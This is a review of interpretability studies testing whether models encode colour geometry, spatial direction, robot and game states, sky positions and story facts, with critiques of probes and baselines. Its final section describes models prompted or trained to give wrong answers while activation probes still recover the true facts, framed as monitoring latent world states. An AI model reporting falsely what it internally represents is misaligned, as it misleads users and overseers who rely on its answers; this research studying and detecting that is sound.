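P_xy is how often words x and y occur together, and P_x P_y is how often they would by chance. The table M compares the two for every pair of words. Simple embedding models learn vectors that approximate the leading eigenvectors of M, after centring. Suppose the words form a cycle, like the months, and M depends only on how far apart two words are on the cycle. The eigenvectors are then sines and cosines, which place the words on a circle. The months can therefore form a circle without the network representing time, as long as pairs the same distance apart, such as January and February or November and December, appear together about equally often.

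Storan and colleagues recovered this circle for the months from 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. They also computed vectors for celestial objects from four old astronomy books with only 131,000 tokens. These vectors partly reproduced the objects' positions in the sky, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55. They did not test colour, but the same mathematics would produce a hue circle if neighbouring hues tend to share contexts.

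Such a circle appears in at least one commercial model. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) took colour names from an online survey and embedded each in a short prompt with an OpenAI text-embedding model. Reduced to three dimensions, the vectors form a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel, from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The loop matches the wheel's order better than its distances, and Modell and colleagues call a match to distance around the wheel only "weakly plausible". They had removed outliers and names that did not obviously refer to a colour, so the loop is cleaner than one made from everyday colour language would be.

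### Nearly a million colour names

In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) tested messier colour names. They collected 953,522 English descriptions of up to five words, such as "rotten meat red", "mysterious skyscape" and "mathematically perfect purple", from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a colour. They scored each description for concreteness and subjectivity with standard word lists and software, and repeated the colour comparison with BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and fastText.

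The match to colour space was low overall and fell as the names became more subjective. The regression from BERT vectors scored 0.40 for names with a colour word and 0.38 for names without one. The small gap suggests that words like "apple" and "moss" carry almost as much usable information about colour as colour words do. With this many examples, the regression could not reach such scores by fitting arbitrary labels. In that respect, the scores are better evidence of decodability than the 0.76 from 2021. FastText was again competitive.

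Loyola and colleagues take the drop as a sign that language models may need grounding (some link to perception) to handle real colour language. That may be right, but the change in design could also have lowered the scores. In 2021, hundreds of chips shared a few word vectors, and the speakers' votes supplied the rest of the colour information. In 2023, each description had its own vector, so the regression could use only the colour information in the vectors themselves.

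Small groups of similar names scored much higher than the whole set. Among the yellows, names about the sun scored 0.81, names about bananas 0.74 and names about taxis 0.53, but all three together scored only 0.45. A linear map that works within one family of names does not work well for others. This is evidence against a single consistent direction for each dimension of colour.

The models did better at comparing colours in words. Given nine solved examples, they had to fill the gap in sentences such as "Rotten meat red is [blank] than Ripe red pepper" from 81 possible comparatives. They often ranked the right one first, even for highly subjective names. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned some structure among colour names that does not translate into colour coordinates. We would need a baseline that always offers the most common comparatives to tell how much of this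 success depends on colour.

### Colour inside newer language models

The 2026 follow-up by Loyola and colleagues covers five text-only models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, and one model that also takes images. It uses centred kernel alignment, which, like RSA, compares two tables of similarities. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the match to CIELAB peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 in the text-only models and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. The match peaked at 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions with a basic colour term and stayed below 0.10 for those without one.

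In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the match to perceived colour was best at layer 0, where the activations are just the stored vectors for the tokens, and worse in later layers. Averaging these vectors over a description ignores word order and involves none of the network's computation. The best match therefore comes from what training stored about individual words, as one would expect if the match reflects co-occurrence.

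Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell warm colours from cool ones. The best probe, at layer 6 of Mistral, was right 96.7% of the time. However, well over half of the English descriptions contain a basic colour term, so a probe could do well by recognising words such as "red" and "blue". The researchers present the probes as showing that geometry predicts performance, but only 12.5% of their 120 correlations between the two were significant, and about 5% would be significant by chance alone. The correlations also use the performance of the probes, not of the language models.

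### Colour in models that see images

Networks that receive images can get colour directly from pixels, so a match to CIELAB is less surprising. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared eleven image networks with a model of human colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. In that model, a colour can be partly red and partly grey. After they statistically controlled for CIELAB distance, the correlation with human categories was about 0.46 for networks trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images and at most 0.28 for the rest. Two networks can therefore match CIELAB about equally well but differ in how closely they match human categories.

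In networks trained to match images with text, their probes on photographs decoded the colour of the main object 12 to 14 percentage points more accurately than the colour of the background. In the reconstruction networks, the gap was at most 2 points. The networks also differ in training data and size, so the training objective may not be the cause.

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, has to keep track of which colour belongs to which object. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) used RSA to test two ways a model could do this. If the model combines reusable codes for colour and shape, its representation of a red square should be somewhat similar to those of a red circle and a blue square. If the model has a separate code for every combination, these similarities should be absent. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and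 0.63 with the second. Reusable codes alone do not specify which colour goes with which shape when several objects are present, and a probe that detects "red" somewhere in an image does not show this either. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models track these pairings with codes for each object's location, and traced errors such as swapped colours to failures of those codes.

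### Changing the colour a model reports

The experiments so far compare activations with colours and do not test whether the models use what they encode, while Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's work on colour terms tests only the text that models produce. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, connected the two by intervening on three vision-language models. For each of six colours they found a direction in activation space, and then replaced one colour's direction with another's in the activations for a photograph:

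h′ = h − (h·a)a + (h·b₀)b, where h·b₀ = h·a

The edit removes the activation h's component along the old colour's direction a and adds the same amount along the new colour's direction b. Savietto and colleagues then asked the model for the object's colour and counted how often it gave the new colour across 300 edits per model.

| Direction taken from | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2.5 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
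| A trained probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| The average activation for the colour | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The averages came from synthetic images of a single coloured shape, yet they changed the reported colour of real objects, such as a red rose that Qwen then described as blue. This is good evidence that the models use these directions. The probe directions mostly failed to change the reported colour. Savietto and colleagues suggest that a probe can separate colours along a "shortcut" direction that the model does not use. However, they trained the probes on scenes with several objects, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. The size of the edit also depends on how far the activation extends along the direction, so a probe direction may have failed partly because the edit was small.

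The same study found that 100 hues form a loop in the models' activations, with the greens bunched together as they are in language. Similarity between these hue vectors predicted the models' confidence in a colour-matching task better than distance on the colour wheel did, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.84 against 0.60 to 0.66. The geometry is therefore related to the models' behaviour, but this part of the evidence is correlational.

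For a text-only model, the closest equivalent is an experiment in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026). They gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color", where a hex code specifies a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. At layer 19, the activations lie on a curved surface with hue running around it. They averaged the activations for each range of hues, moved one prompt's activation step by step from one average to the next, and recorded the probabilities of seven colour names. The probabilities changed smoothly to match the hue.

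This experiment shows that activations organised by hue affect the output of a model trained on text alone. But the edit was made at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces a colour name, so it may only have changed which word the model was preparing to output. The prompts also specify colours numerically, unlike ordinary colour language. Neither this experiment nor the one on images edited activations along a linear map fitted to CIELAB, so it remains untested whether a language model uses the perceptual geometry that Abdou and colleagues found in representations of colour words.

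## Reading spatial direction and position

The best-known experiment on direction tests a model's written answers, not its activations. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) showed text-only models a few small grids labelled with direction words and asked them to label new ones. Researchers who read activations have looked for a robot's position, a game-playing agent's future moves, the layout of a described scene and the positions of stars in the sky.

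### Naming directions in a grid of digits

Each grid consists of zeros and a single 1, and its label names the position of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. The prompt contains 20 labelled grids and then a new grid for the model to label, which differs in size or in the position of the 1. In a harder version, the examples leave out some directions. They might cover north, east and northeast, and the model then has to name south, west and southwest. Patel and Pavlick ran the same tests with the words left, right, up, down, top and bottom. They used four GPT-2 models and the much larger GPT-3 (175 billion parameters).

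Similar grids may appear beside direction words in the training text, so correct answers could come from memory. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the labels. After a quarter turn, a 1 at the top is labelled "east", on the right "south", at the bottom "west" and on the left "north". Memorised pairs of grids and words then give wrong answers, but the relations among the words are intact, since west is still opposite east. They also made random worlds by assigning the words to places arbitrarily, which destroyed the relations. A model that relies on the relations should do equally well in true and rotated worlds, and badly in random ones.

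The colour version replaces the grids with RGB (red, green and blue) codes, and the model has to name the colour. The prompt contains 63 of the 367 named colours, made up of the primary and secondary colours and 57 from a single region, such as the reds. The model is then tested on colours from outside that region. In an easier version, most of the examples come from all over the colour space. GPT-3's first answer was correct in the following percentages of cases.

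| Task | True world | Rotated | Random | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, new grids | 43 | 46 | 18 | 13 |
| Left, right, up and so on, new grids | 45 | 44 | 16 | 16 |
| Compass directions left out of the examples | 30 | 29 | 8 | 13 |
| Left, right, up and so on, left out of the examples | 28 | 27 | 13 | 16 |
| Colours from other regions | 23 | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Colours, examples from all regions | 42 | 41 | 14 | 0 |

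"Guessing" means picking at random from the words in the category. The GPT-2 models did no better than that on directions.

GPT-3's scores follow the predicted pattern, which is good evidence against simple memorisation, but they are modest even though the scoring is generous and counts part of the right label as correct ("green" for "dark green"). When Patel and Pavlick required an exact match, the score for compass directions left out at random fell from 29% to 14%, about the level of guessing, although this rule also rejects a correct word followed by other text. GPT-3 also failed on combinations, labelling the diagonals correctly 12% of the time after examples of only north, south, east and west. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

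Even a perfect score would not show how the model arrives at its answers. Its activations might place north and south at opposite ends of one axis, as on a compass, or it might equally have stored the separate facts that north is the opposite of south and east the opposite of west. Either would produce the same answers in rotated worlds. Patel and Pavlick conclude that GPT-3 learns a "conceptual space" from text, and others have gone further. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) groups their paper with two studies of activations as evidence that language models can acquire implicit world models. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the colour result to suggest that the model's representations of colour terms have nearly the structure of RGB space. That may be true, but testing it requires examining the representations.

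### Tracking a robot through a program

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, looked for direction and position inside a model. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs in Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot on an 8 by 8 grid. The robot can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up markers. Each training text contains five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program that turns each starting grid into its result, but it omits the grids in between. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

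Jin and Rinard averaged the model's activations over all layers at each step as it wrote a program. They fitted probes to these averages to predict three things about the robot after the command that the model was about to write: its position relative to the start, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle blocks its way. Measured by the geometric mean of the three accuracies, a linear probe scored 63.2% and a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. For direction alone, which has four possible values, the linear probe was right 47% to 60% of the time, depending on how far the program had run, and the nonlinear probe was right 75% to 89% of the time. Most of the evidence that the model tracks direction therefore comes from the nonlinear probe, which might be computing part of the direction itself.

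Their control addresses this problem. Suppose the activations contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe learns to carry them out. A probe should then be able to learn different meanings for the same commands just as well. The control has four steps:

1. Keep the trained model, its programs and its activations as they are.
2. Change what the commands mean. In the "flip" version, turning left and turning right swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, all five commands change, so that "turn right" means "move forward", for example.
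3. Run every program again under the new meanings to get new positions and directions.
4. Train a new probe to predict these from the old activations, and compare its score with that of the original probe.

Take a robot that faces north and a program of three commands. The labels for the probe would be as follows.

| Command | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | At the start, facing east | At the start, facing west | One square north, facing north |
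| Move | One square east, facing east | One square west, facing west | One square north, facing west |
| Turn left | One square east, facing north | One square west, facing north | One square north, facing north |

The new probe did worse in every case. This is expected if the activations already contain the robot's true state, because the probe would then have to convert that state into a different one.

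| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The gaps also widened for the linear probe over the second half of training, as the model became better at writing correct programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the activations contain more than a record of the commands.

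The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. Two of the five commands turn the robot under the original meanings, but four do under the adversarial ones, so direction changes more often and may be harder to predict from any activations. The flip version avoids this problem, but it mostly produces a mirror image of the true path. A probe can recover the mirrored path fairly easily from the true state, so one would expect a small gap even if the model tracks the robot.

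The prompt also includes the final grids, which match the program only under the original meanings. The activations might therefore contain the robot's final direction because the model got it from those grids. Jin and Rinard tested this by blanking out the final grids and feeding in the programs command by command. The linear probe's gap fell from 5.9 to 0.4 points for flip and from 10.1 to 7.0 for adversarial. Part of this drop may reflect unfamiliar input, since training included no blank final grids. Still, the control gives only modest support for the claim that the model computes the robot's state from the commands.

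Simple recall of the training data is a less likely explanation. The training programs all have at least six commands, so the training texts never include the result of a shorter program. Yet the linear probe predicted the robot's position correctly in 85% of cases after one command and 60% after five.

Jin and Rinard call their control a "semantic probing intervention", but it changes only the probe's labels, not the model's activations. It helps separate what the model computes from what the probe computes, but it does not test whether the model uses the robot's position and direction to generate the next command.

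### Planned moves in Sokoban

A network that acts in a world might also represent the directions of future movements. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of planned movements in an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game responds to its moves. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board.

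Bush and colleagues defined two labels for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The labels depend on the agent's later moves and can't be read off the board, so the researchers let the agent play 3,000 games and then labelled each earlier moment in hindsight. They tested the probes on another 1,000 games.

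The smallest probe predicts the label of a square from the 32 numbers for that square alone. With five classes, it has 160 weights, far too few to memorise thousands of games. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues replaced plain accuracy with the macro F1 score, which is the average of the probe's F1 scores on the five classes. A probe that always answers "never" gets at most 0.2.

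Probes on the agent's activations did far better than the same kind of probe on the raw board. Letting a probe also read the eight surrounding squares helped a great deal on the raw board but hardly at all on the activations, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square at that square. The raw board is a fairly weak baseline, because a single square shows only what is there now, while the agent's activations for that square already combine information from other parts of the board. Beating this baseline shows that the agent has gathered relevant information in one place, but not that the information guides its moves.

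The form of the decoded plans and the effects of editing them provide stronger evidence. The pushes predicted across the whole board usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent first plans a short route, then switches to a longer one because the short one is blocked. Bush and colleagues could also make the agent form and carry out a different plan by editing the plan in its activations, which is better evidence that the agent uses the plan than any probe score on held-out games.

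### Maps in networks trained on mazes and grids

Probing studies of maze-solving networks have mostly tested for the layout of the maze rather than the route through it. In 2023, Michael Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained small transformers on mazes written as lists of connected cells, each followed by its solution. They reported that a linear probe could reconstruct the whole maze from the activation at a single token. The network had gathered the connections into one vector in a linearly readable form, but it did not have to discover them, because the input lists them all.

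Networks trained on spatial tasks do not always form a clear map of position. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares a model trained on a foraging task with models trained on shortest paths. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. By layer 7 of the foraging model, the two main directions lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes of the grid. The shortest-path models had no clear map at any layer, and one of them represented squares on opposite sides of the central axis almost identically. A linear probe might still find position in those models, since PCA misses information that accounts for little of the variation. But the comparison suggests that what a network has to predict affects whether a map dominates its activations.

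### Layouts described in words

With ordinary language models, researchers can describe a scene in the prompt and look for its layout in the activations. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues did this with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025). They used sentences of the form "The cup is above the table", with about 60 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. They set aside a tenth of the objects for testing. A linear probe on the activation at the last token before the full stop identified the relation with an accuracy of 1.00 at each of the three layers they report.

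This score is weak evidence that the model represents spatial position. Every sentence contains the relation word, so a program that searched for the word "above" would also be right every time. The probe shows that the relation word can still be decoded a few tokens later, but not whether the model represents the cup's position or has only retained the word.

Tehenan and colleagues rely more on geometry. If the model has a spatial map, "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right". This holds only partly in the full activation space. At layer 24, the direction for "left" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the reverse of "right", but the similarity for "in front" and "behind" is only 0.11. For the four diagonals in a plane, the average similarity between the sum of two relations and their combination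 is 0.40. It rises to 0.99 after the vectors are projected onto two dimensions chosen by PCA. This projection discards most of what does not fit the pattern and leaves the vectors few ways to differ, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence about the model than the 0.40.

Tehenan and colleagues also added the direction for a relation to the activation at the final token, asked the model where the object was, and checked whether the answer contained the matching word. It did in all 100 cases each for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, but that does not explain why the single word "behind" did worst. The success on the other relations shows that these directions affect the output. However, since the answer is the relation word itself, the edit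 may have made the model more likely to write "above" without moving anything in a represented scene. A better test would be to ask the model something that follows from the layout, such as which object is higher.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, avoid much of this problem. Their prompts describe several objects on a grid, one relation at a time, as in "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt." The sentences come in random order, and the choice between "the ball is left of the plane" and "the plane is right of the ball" is also random. After the description, the prompt lists the objects again in a fixed order, and the probe reads the activations at these repeated names. No relation word appears next to these names, so the model must have attached the spatial information to the objects.

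The probe consists of a matrix B and one direction p_r for each type of relation r. For two objects with activations h_i and h_j, it computes

δ = B(h_i − h_j)

The length of δ should reflect how many steps apart the objects are, and the angle between δ and p_r should show whether relation r holds. The number of steps matters for objects that never share a sentence. In the example, placing the plane relative to the shirt requires combining both sentences.

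In Llama 3 8B, the rank correlation between decoded and true distances peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers. The correlation for relation type peaked at 0.5 to 0.7 across five kinds of structure, including layouts, family trees and metro maps. Both correlations were near zero in networks with random weights. The probes still performed above the baseline with new wordings, such as "leftward of", and did less well with new object names. Their performance fell as the number of objects grew.

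Diego-Simón and colleagues then asked the model questions about the described structures, each answered by the name of an object or person. Adding a probe direction to the activation of the correct answer's token made the model more likely to answer correctly, and subtracting the direction made it less likely to. The effect was clearest in the middle layers. Because the answer is not a relation word, this is better evidence that the model uses the decoded structure. The evidence would be stronger if an edit that moved one object made the model name the specific other object required by the new layout.

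### Places and stars learned in training

A prompt that mentions only "Orion" contains no direction, so if a probe can tell where Orion is in the sky, the information must come from the model's training. The usual design for such questions comes from Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024). They gave Llama 2 models the names of many thousands of places, took the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to latitude and longitude. They then tested the regression on places left out of the fit. The design is easy to repeat with other kinds of location, though simple text statistics already predict some of the same coordinates.

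Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, applied a similar method in July 2026 to seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and took the activation at the last token. They then reduced the activations to their eight main components by PCA, and fitted a linear regression from these to a point on a sphere:

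x = sin(Dec), y = cos(Dec) sin(RA), z = cos(Dec) cos(RA)

Declination (Dec) and right ascension (RA) are the sky's equivalents of latitude and longitude. Each object's position was predicted by a regression fitted to all the other objects. In six of the seven models, regressions on the best layers explained 65% to 85% of the variance, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions usually land in roughly the right part of the sky.

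The regression has only eight inputs, so it has little capacity to fit arbitrary positions. But leaving out one object is an easy test, because nearby objects stay in the fit. When the star Betelgeuse is left out, for example, the fit still includes Rigel, the Orion Nebula and the constellation Orion. Leaving out whole regions of the sky would show whether the regression can also predict positions in regions it was not fitted on.

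The map's spherical shape is better established. On a flat chart, stars with right ascensions of 1 and 359 degrees are at opposite edges, although they are close together in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the distances between activations with distances on a flat chart and on a sphere. The activation distances fitted the sphere, and including right ascension as a separate flat coordinate added nothing to the fit.

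It is less clear what the models do with this map. The signal nearly vanished from the eight main components when the sentences were about something else, such as an object's age or discovery. In the sentences about neighbours, the model is about to name a nearby object. Objects in the same part of the sky share many neighbours, so their activations could be similar because the models are about to produce similar answers. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also do not settle how much of the geometry comes from co-occurrence in the training text.

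When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the models directly for coordinates, those that reason before answering placed most objects within one degree, far more precisely than the regression did. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did so for over 70% of objects, though its activations had shown hardly any readable map. A model can evidently give accurate positions without this representation, at least in a form the regression can detect. Berdnikov and Liokumovich made no interventions, and they list the map's role as an open question.

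### Why one kind of direction is not evidence for another

These studies all report that direction or position is decodable, but different things determine their labels. In Sokoban, the label depends on what the agent will do, so two agents facing the same board could have different labels. In a described scene, replacing "left" with "right" in the prompt changes the label. A star's position does not depend on the prompt. Jin and Rinard's robot is a mixed case, because its direction depends on the commands so far and on one the model has not yet written.

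The baseline has to predict the label from the label's source: the visible board for a planned move, the words in the prompt for a described layout, and the statistics of the training text for a memorised place. A probe could read one kind of direction from a model and fail to read the others. A language model that stores the positions of stars may not be able to keep track of a cup and a table, and a Sokoban agent can plan moves without representing the word "left".

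Even a single model may use different directions in activation space for different spatial tasks. Diego-Simón and colleagues compared the subspaces that their probes found in Llama 3 for the five kinds of described structure. Most barely overlapped, including those for grid layouts and metro maps, although both involve position. Only the subspaces for grid layouts and for statements such as "x is greater than z" clearly overlapped. This may reflect a shared code for order, and training a probe on one task and applying it to the other would test that.

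## Reading true-or-false facts about a described world

The layouts in the previous experiments stay fixed once the prompt has described them. In a story, later sentences change the situation, often without stating every change. If a chest holds only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the reader has to infer that the chest is now empty. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether linear probes can recover such unstated changes from a language model's activations.

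### Beakers and text adventures

Li, Nye and Andreas used BART and T5, language models with 139 million and 220 million parameters, already trained on large collections of ordinary text. Each has an encoder, which turns the text so far into activations, and a decoder, which writes the continuation. The researchers trained both models further to predict the next step in two small worlds, then froze the encoder and probed it.

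In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of seven beakers (e.g. "the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld generates text adventures in which a player walks between rooms, opens containers and picks things up. The text describes a room, then alternates between the player's actions and the game's responses. The TextWorld probes were trained on 79 generated worlds and tested on nine others.

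The state of each world is a list of propositions. Some give a property, such as "the chest is open" or "the third beaker has 2 green", and others a relation, such as "the key is in the chest". Every proposition in Alchemy is either true or false, because the text specifies the starting contents in full. In TextWorld a proposition can also be unknown, since the player may not have looked inside the chest yet. Li, Nye and Andreas estimated which facts a player could know by training a separate BART model to predict facts from game transcripts, and they labelled a proposition unknown when the model's prediction was uncertain.

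The probe labels a proposition in three steps:

1. Write the proposition as a sentence, run it through the same encoder and average the activations, which gives a vector p.
2. Average the activations of the words in the story that refer to the entity, which gives a vector e. In Alchemy these are the eight tokens of the beaker's initial description, and in TextWorld they are all mentions of the object.
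3. Compute a score for each possible label and choose the highest.

For TextWorld the score is

score_k = pᵀW_k e + b_k, where k is true, false or unknown

In Alchemy, the probe instead picks the amount and colour whose sentence best matches a linear transformation of e, and labels all other contents false. The probe is linear because, for any one proposition, p is fixed and the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in e. But the network also supplies p. When Li, Nye and Andreas built p from hand-coded features and a small trained network instead, the share of beakers the BART probe got right fell from 75.0% to 45.7%.

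### Why whole states score so much lower than entities

An entity counts as correct only if the probe labels every proposition about it correctly, and a state counts as correct only if every entity in it does. In TextWorld, pairs of entities also count as entities. The table gives percentages. "Further training" means training on text from the two worlds.

| | Alchemy entities | Alchemy states | TextWorld entities | TextWorld states |
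|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| BART without further training | 69.3 | 1.1 | 91.1 | 23.2 |
| T5 without further training | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| Further training only | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| Random weights | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assume nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Most common final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

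Most of the gap in Alchemy between accuracy on single beakers and accuracy on whole states arises because a whole state counts as right only if all seven beakers are right. If errors on the beakers were independent, the probe would get whole states right 0.75⁷ = 13.3% of the time for BART and 0.755⁷ = 14.0% for T5. The T5 estimate is close to the actual 14.3%. BART's actual accuracy is lower, at 7.6%, partly because some beakers are harder than others. The BART probe is wrong on 13.3% of beakers that no instruction has changed and on 44.6% of those that have changed. About 37% of beakers change, or 2.6 out of seven, so allowing for this difference lowers the expected whole-state accuracy to 0.867^4.4 × 0.554^2.6, or about 11%.

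Li, Nye and Andreas do not give the number of items in a TextWorld state, but about 15 independent items for BART and 20 for T5 would produce the observed scores. But the errors are very unevenly spread. The BART probe got all the properties right in 94.5% of states, but all the relations right in only 49.6%. Its error rate was highest, at 11.8%, for compass relations between rooms, such as whether the kitchen is east of the bedroom, compared with 0.04% for whether something is open. This is surprising because the rooms had the same layout in every game.

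In TextWorld, always giving the most common final state already gets 81.8% of entities right, which makes the probe's high scores less impressive. In Alchemy, the probe beats the assumption that nothing changed by about 12 points. The BART probe's 55% accuracy on changed beakers is more informative, since the no-change baseline gets all of these wrong. Even so, every wrong answer was either the beaker's initial contents or "empty". A rule that calls a beaker empty whenever an instruction drains it might get many of the changed beakers right without tracking amounts, and none of the baselines tests this. The error rate also rose from 11.3% after one instruction to 33.4% after four.

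Some of the missing information may be present in nonlinear form. Li, Nye and Andreas trained a BART decoder to write out the final state from the same activations, and it got 53.5% of whole Alchemy states right, compared with 0% from those of an encoder with random weights. But like any nonlinear probe, the decoder may have computed part of the answer itself, in this case by carrying out the instructions.

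Li, Nye and Andreas attribute most of the probe's success to pretraining on ordinary text, and the scores support this. T5 did nearly as well on Alchemy entities without further training, while models trained only on text from the small worlds did no better than a baseline that assumes nothing changed. But pretraining also teaches a model what words like "drain" mean, and a few thousand examples may be too few to learn that. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the models learned to track states during pretraining.

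### Where the facts are, and what happens when they are swapped

Li, Nye and Andreas also probed single words in each beaker's initial description, and slides from a talk by Andreas (2021) give the accuracy for each word. The final contents of a beaker were easiest to read from its colour word, with 74.3% of beakers correct for BART and 67.9% for T5. From the colour word of the next beaker, the scores were 34.5% and 32.9%, barely above the 32.4% from always guessing the most common state. The information was much less local in TextWorld, where reading an object's state from mentions of a randomly chosen other object reduced entity accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

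The colour words come before all the instructions. Their representations can reflect the result of those instructions only because the encoders of BART and T5 let each word draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The state that the probe reads changes from one sentence to the next, but the encoder recomputes it from the whole text each time a sentence is added instead of updating a running record.

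To test whether the decoder uses this information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of texts with the same starting contents. The first text ends by completely draining beaker 1, for example, and the second by completely draining beaker 2. They encoded both, then replaced the activations for beaker 2's description in the first encoding with those from the second. This mixed encoding, which no real text produced, should represent a world in which both beakers are empty. The decoder then wrote the next instruction, and a program checked whether that instruction was possible in that world.

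After the swap, 57.7% of BART's instructions and 75.4% of T5's were possible with both beakers empty, compared with at most 20.4% and 37.9% without it. When the decoder used the unmodified first encoding, 96.2% and 93.0% of instructions were possible given that text's one empty beaker. The activations of a beaker's description therefore affect what the models write about that beaker.

The swap replaced whole activations and did not use the probe, so it does not show that the decoder relies on the same information the probe reads. The new activations could also simply carry the fact that an instruction has just mentioned beaker 2, and the decoder may have learned to leave such beakers alone. Draining a beaker only halfway would separate these explanations. Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, was more negative, because tests of model predictions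 suggested that such models either do not capture the world state or do not use it.

### Attaching facts to the right person

Detecting "Laos" and "Peru" in the activations for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." does not show who lives where, just as detecting colours and shapes in an image does not show which shape has which colour. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that models mark such pairs with "binding ID vectors". The activation for "Alice" is roughly the sum of a vector for the name and a vector that marks the first pair, and the activation for "Laos" contains a matching mark. Swapping the marks of Alice and Bob makes the model answer that Alice lives in Peru.

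Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these marks to read whole propositions from Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions. Four linear probes detect names, countries, occupations and foods in the activations. The method then matches each country, occupation or food to the name with the most similar mark, measuring similarity in a 50-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activations.

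They found this subspace through its effect on the model's answers. First they moved the marks of two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they calculated which small changes to a name and a country, made together, would raise the probability of the correct answer. Swapping two names' activations within this subspace also swapped the model's answers, including in texts with a third person. This part of the method therefore has causal support that an ordinary probe lacks.

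Each test text gives three facts about each of two people. The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of simple template texts, 55% of short stories and 26% of Spanish translations. Feng and colleagues also report the overlap between the decoded and true facts (the number in both lists divided by the number in either), which was 0.99, 0.90 and 0.78. With a random subspace, the overlap on the template texts was 0.33. A method that detected all six values but assigned half of them to the wrong person would get the same score, since three facts would be in both lists and nine in either. The rise from 0.33 to 0.99 therefore measures how well the method attaches facts to people.

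The probes stayed accurate when the model's answers did not. After the prefix "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers got all six facts right for only 7% of template texts, while the probes did so for 98%. When Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers in Spanish, its answers had an overlap of 0.00 with the truth, compared with 0.68 for the probes. They conclude that language models often keep a faithful world model but report it unfaithfully. A more cautious reading is that the activations still record which words belong together in the text, since little in the prefix or the extra training would have pushed the model to erase that information.

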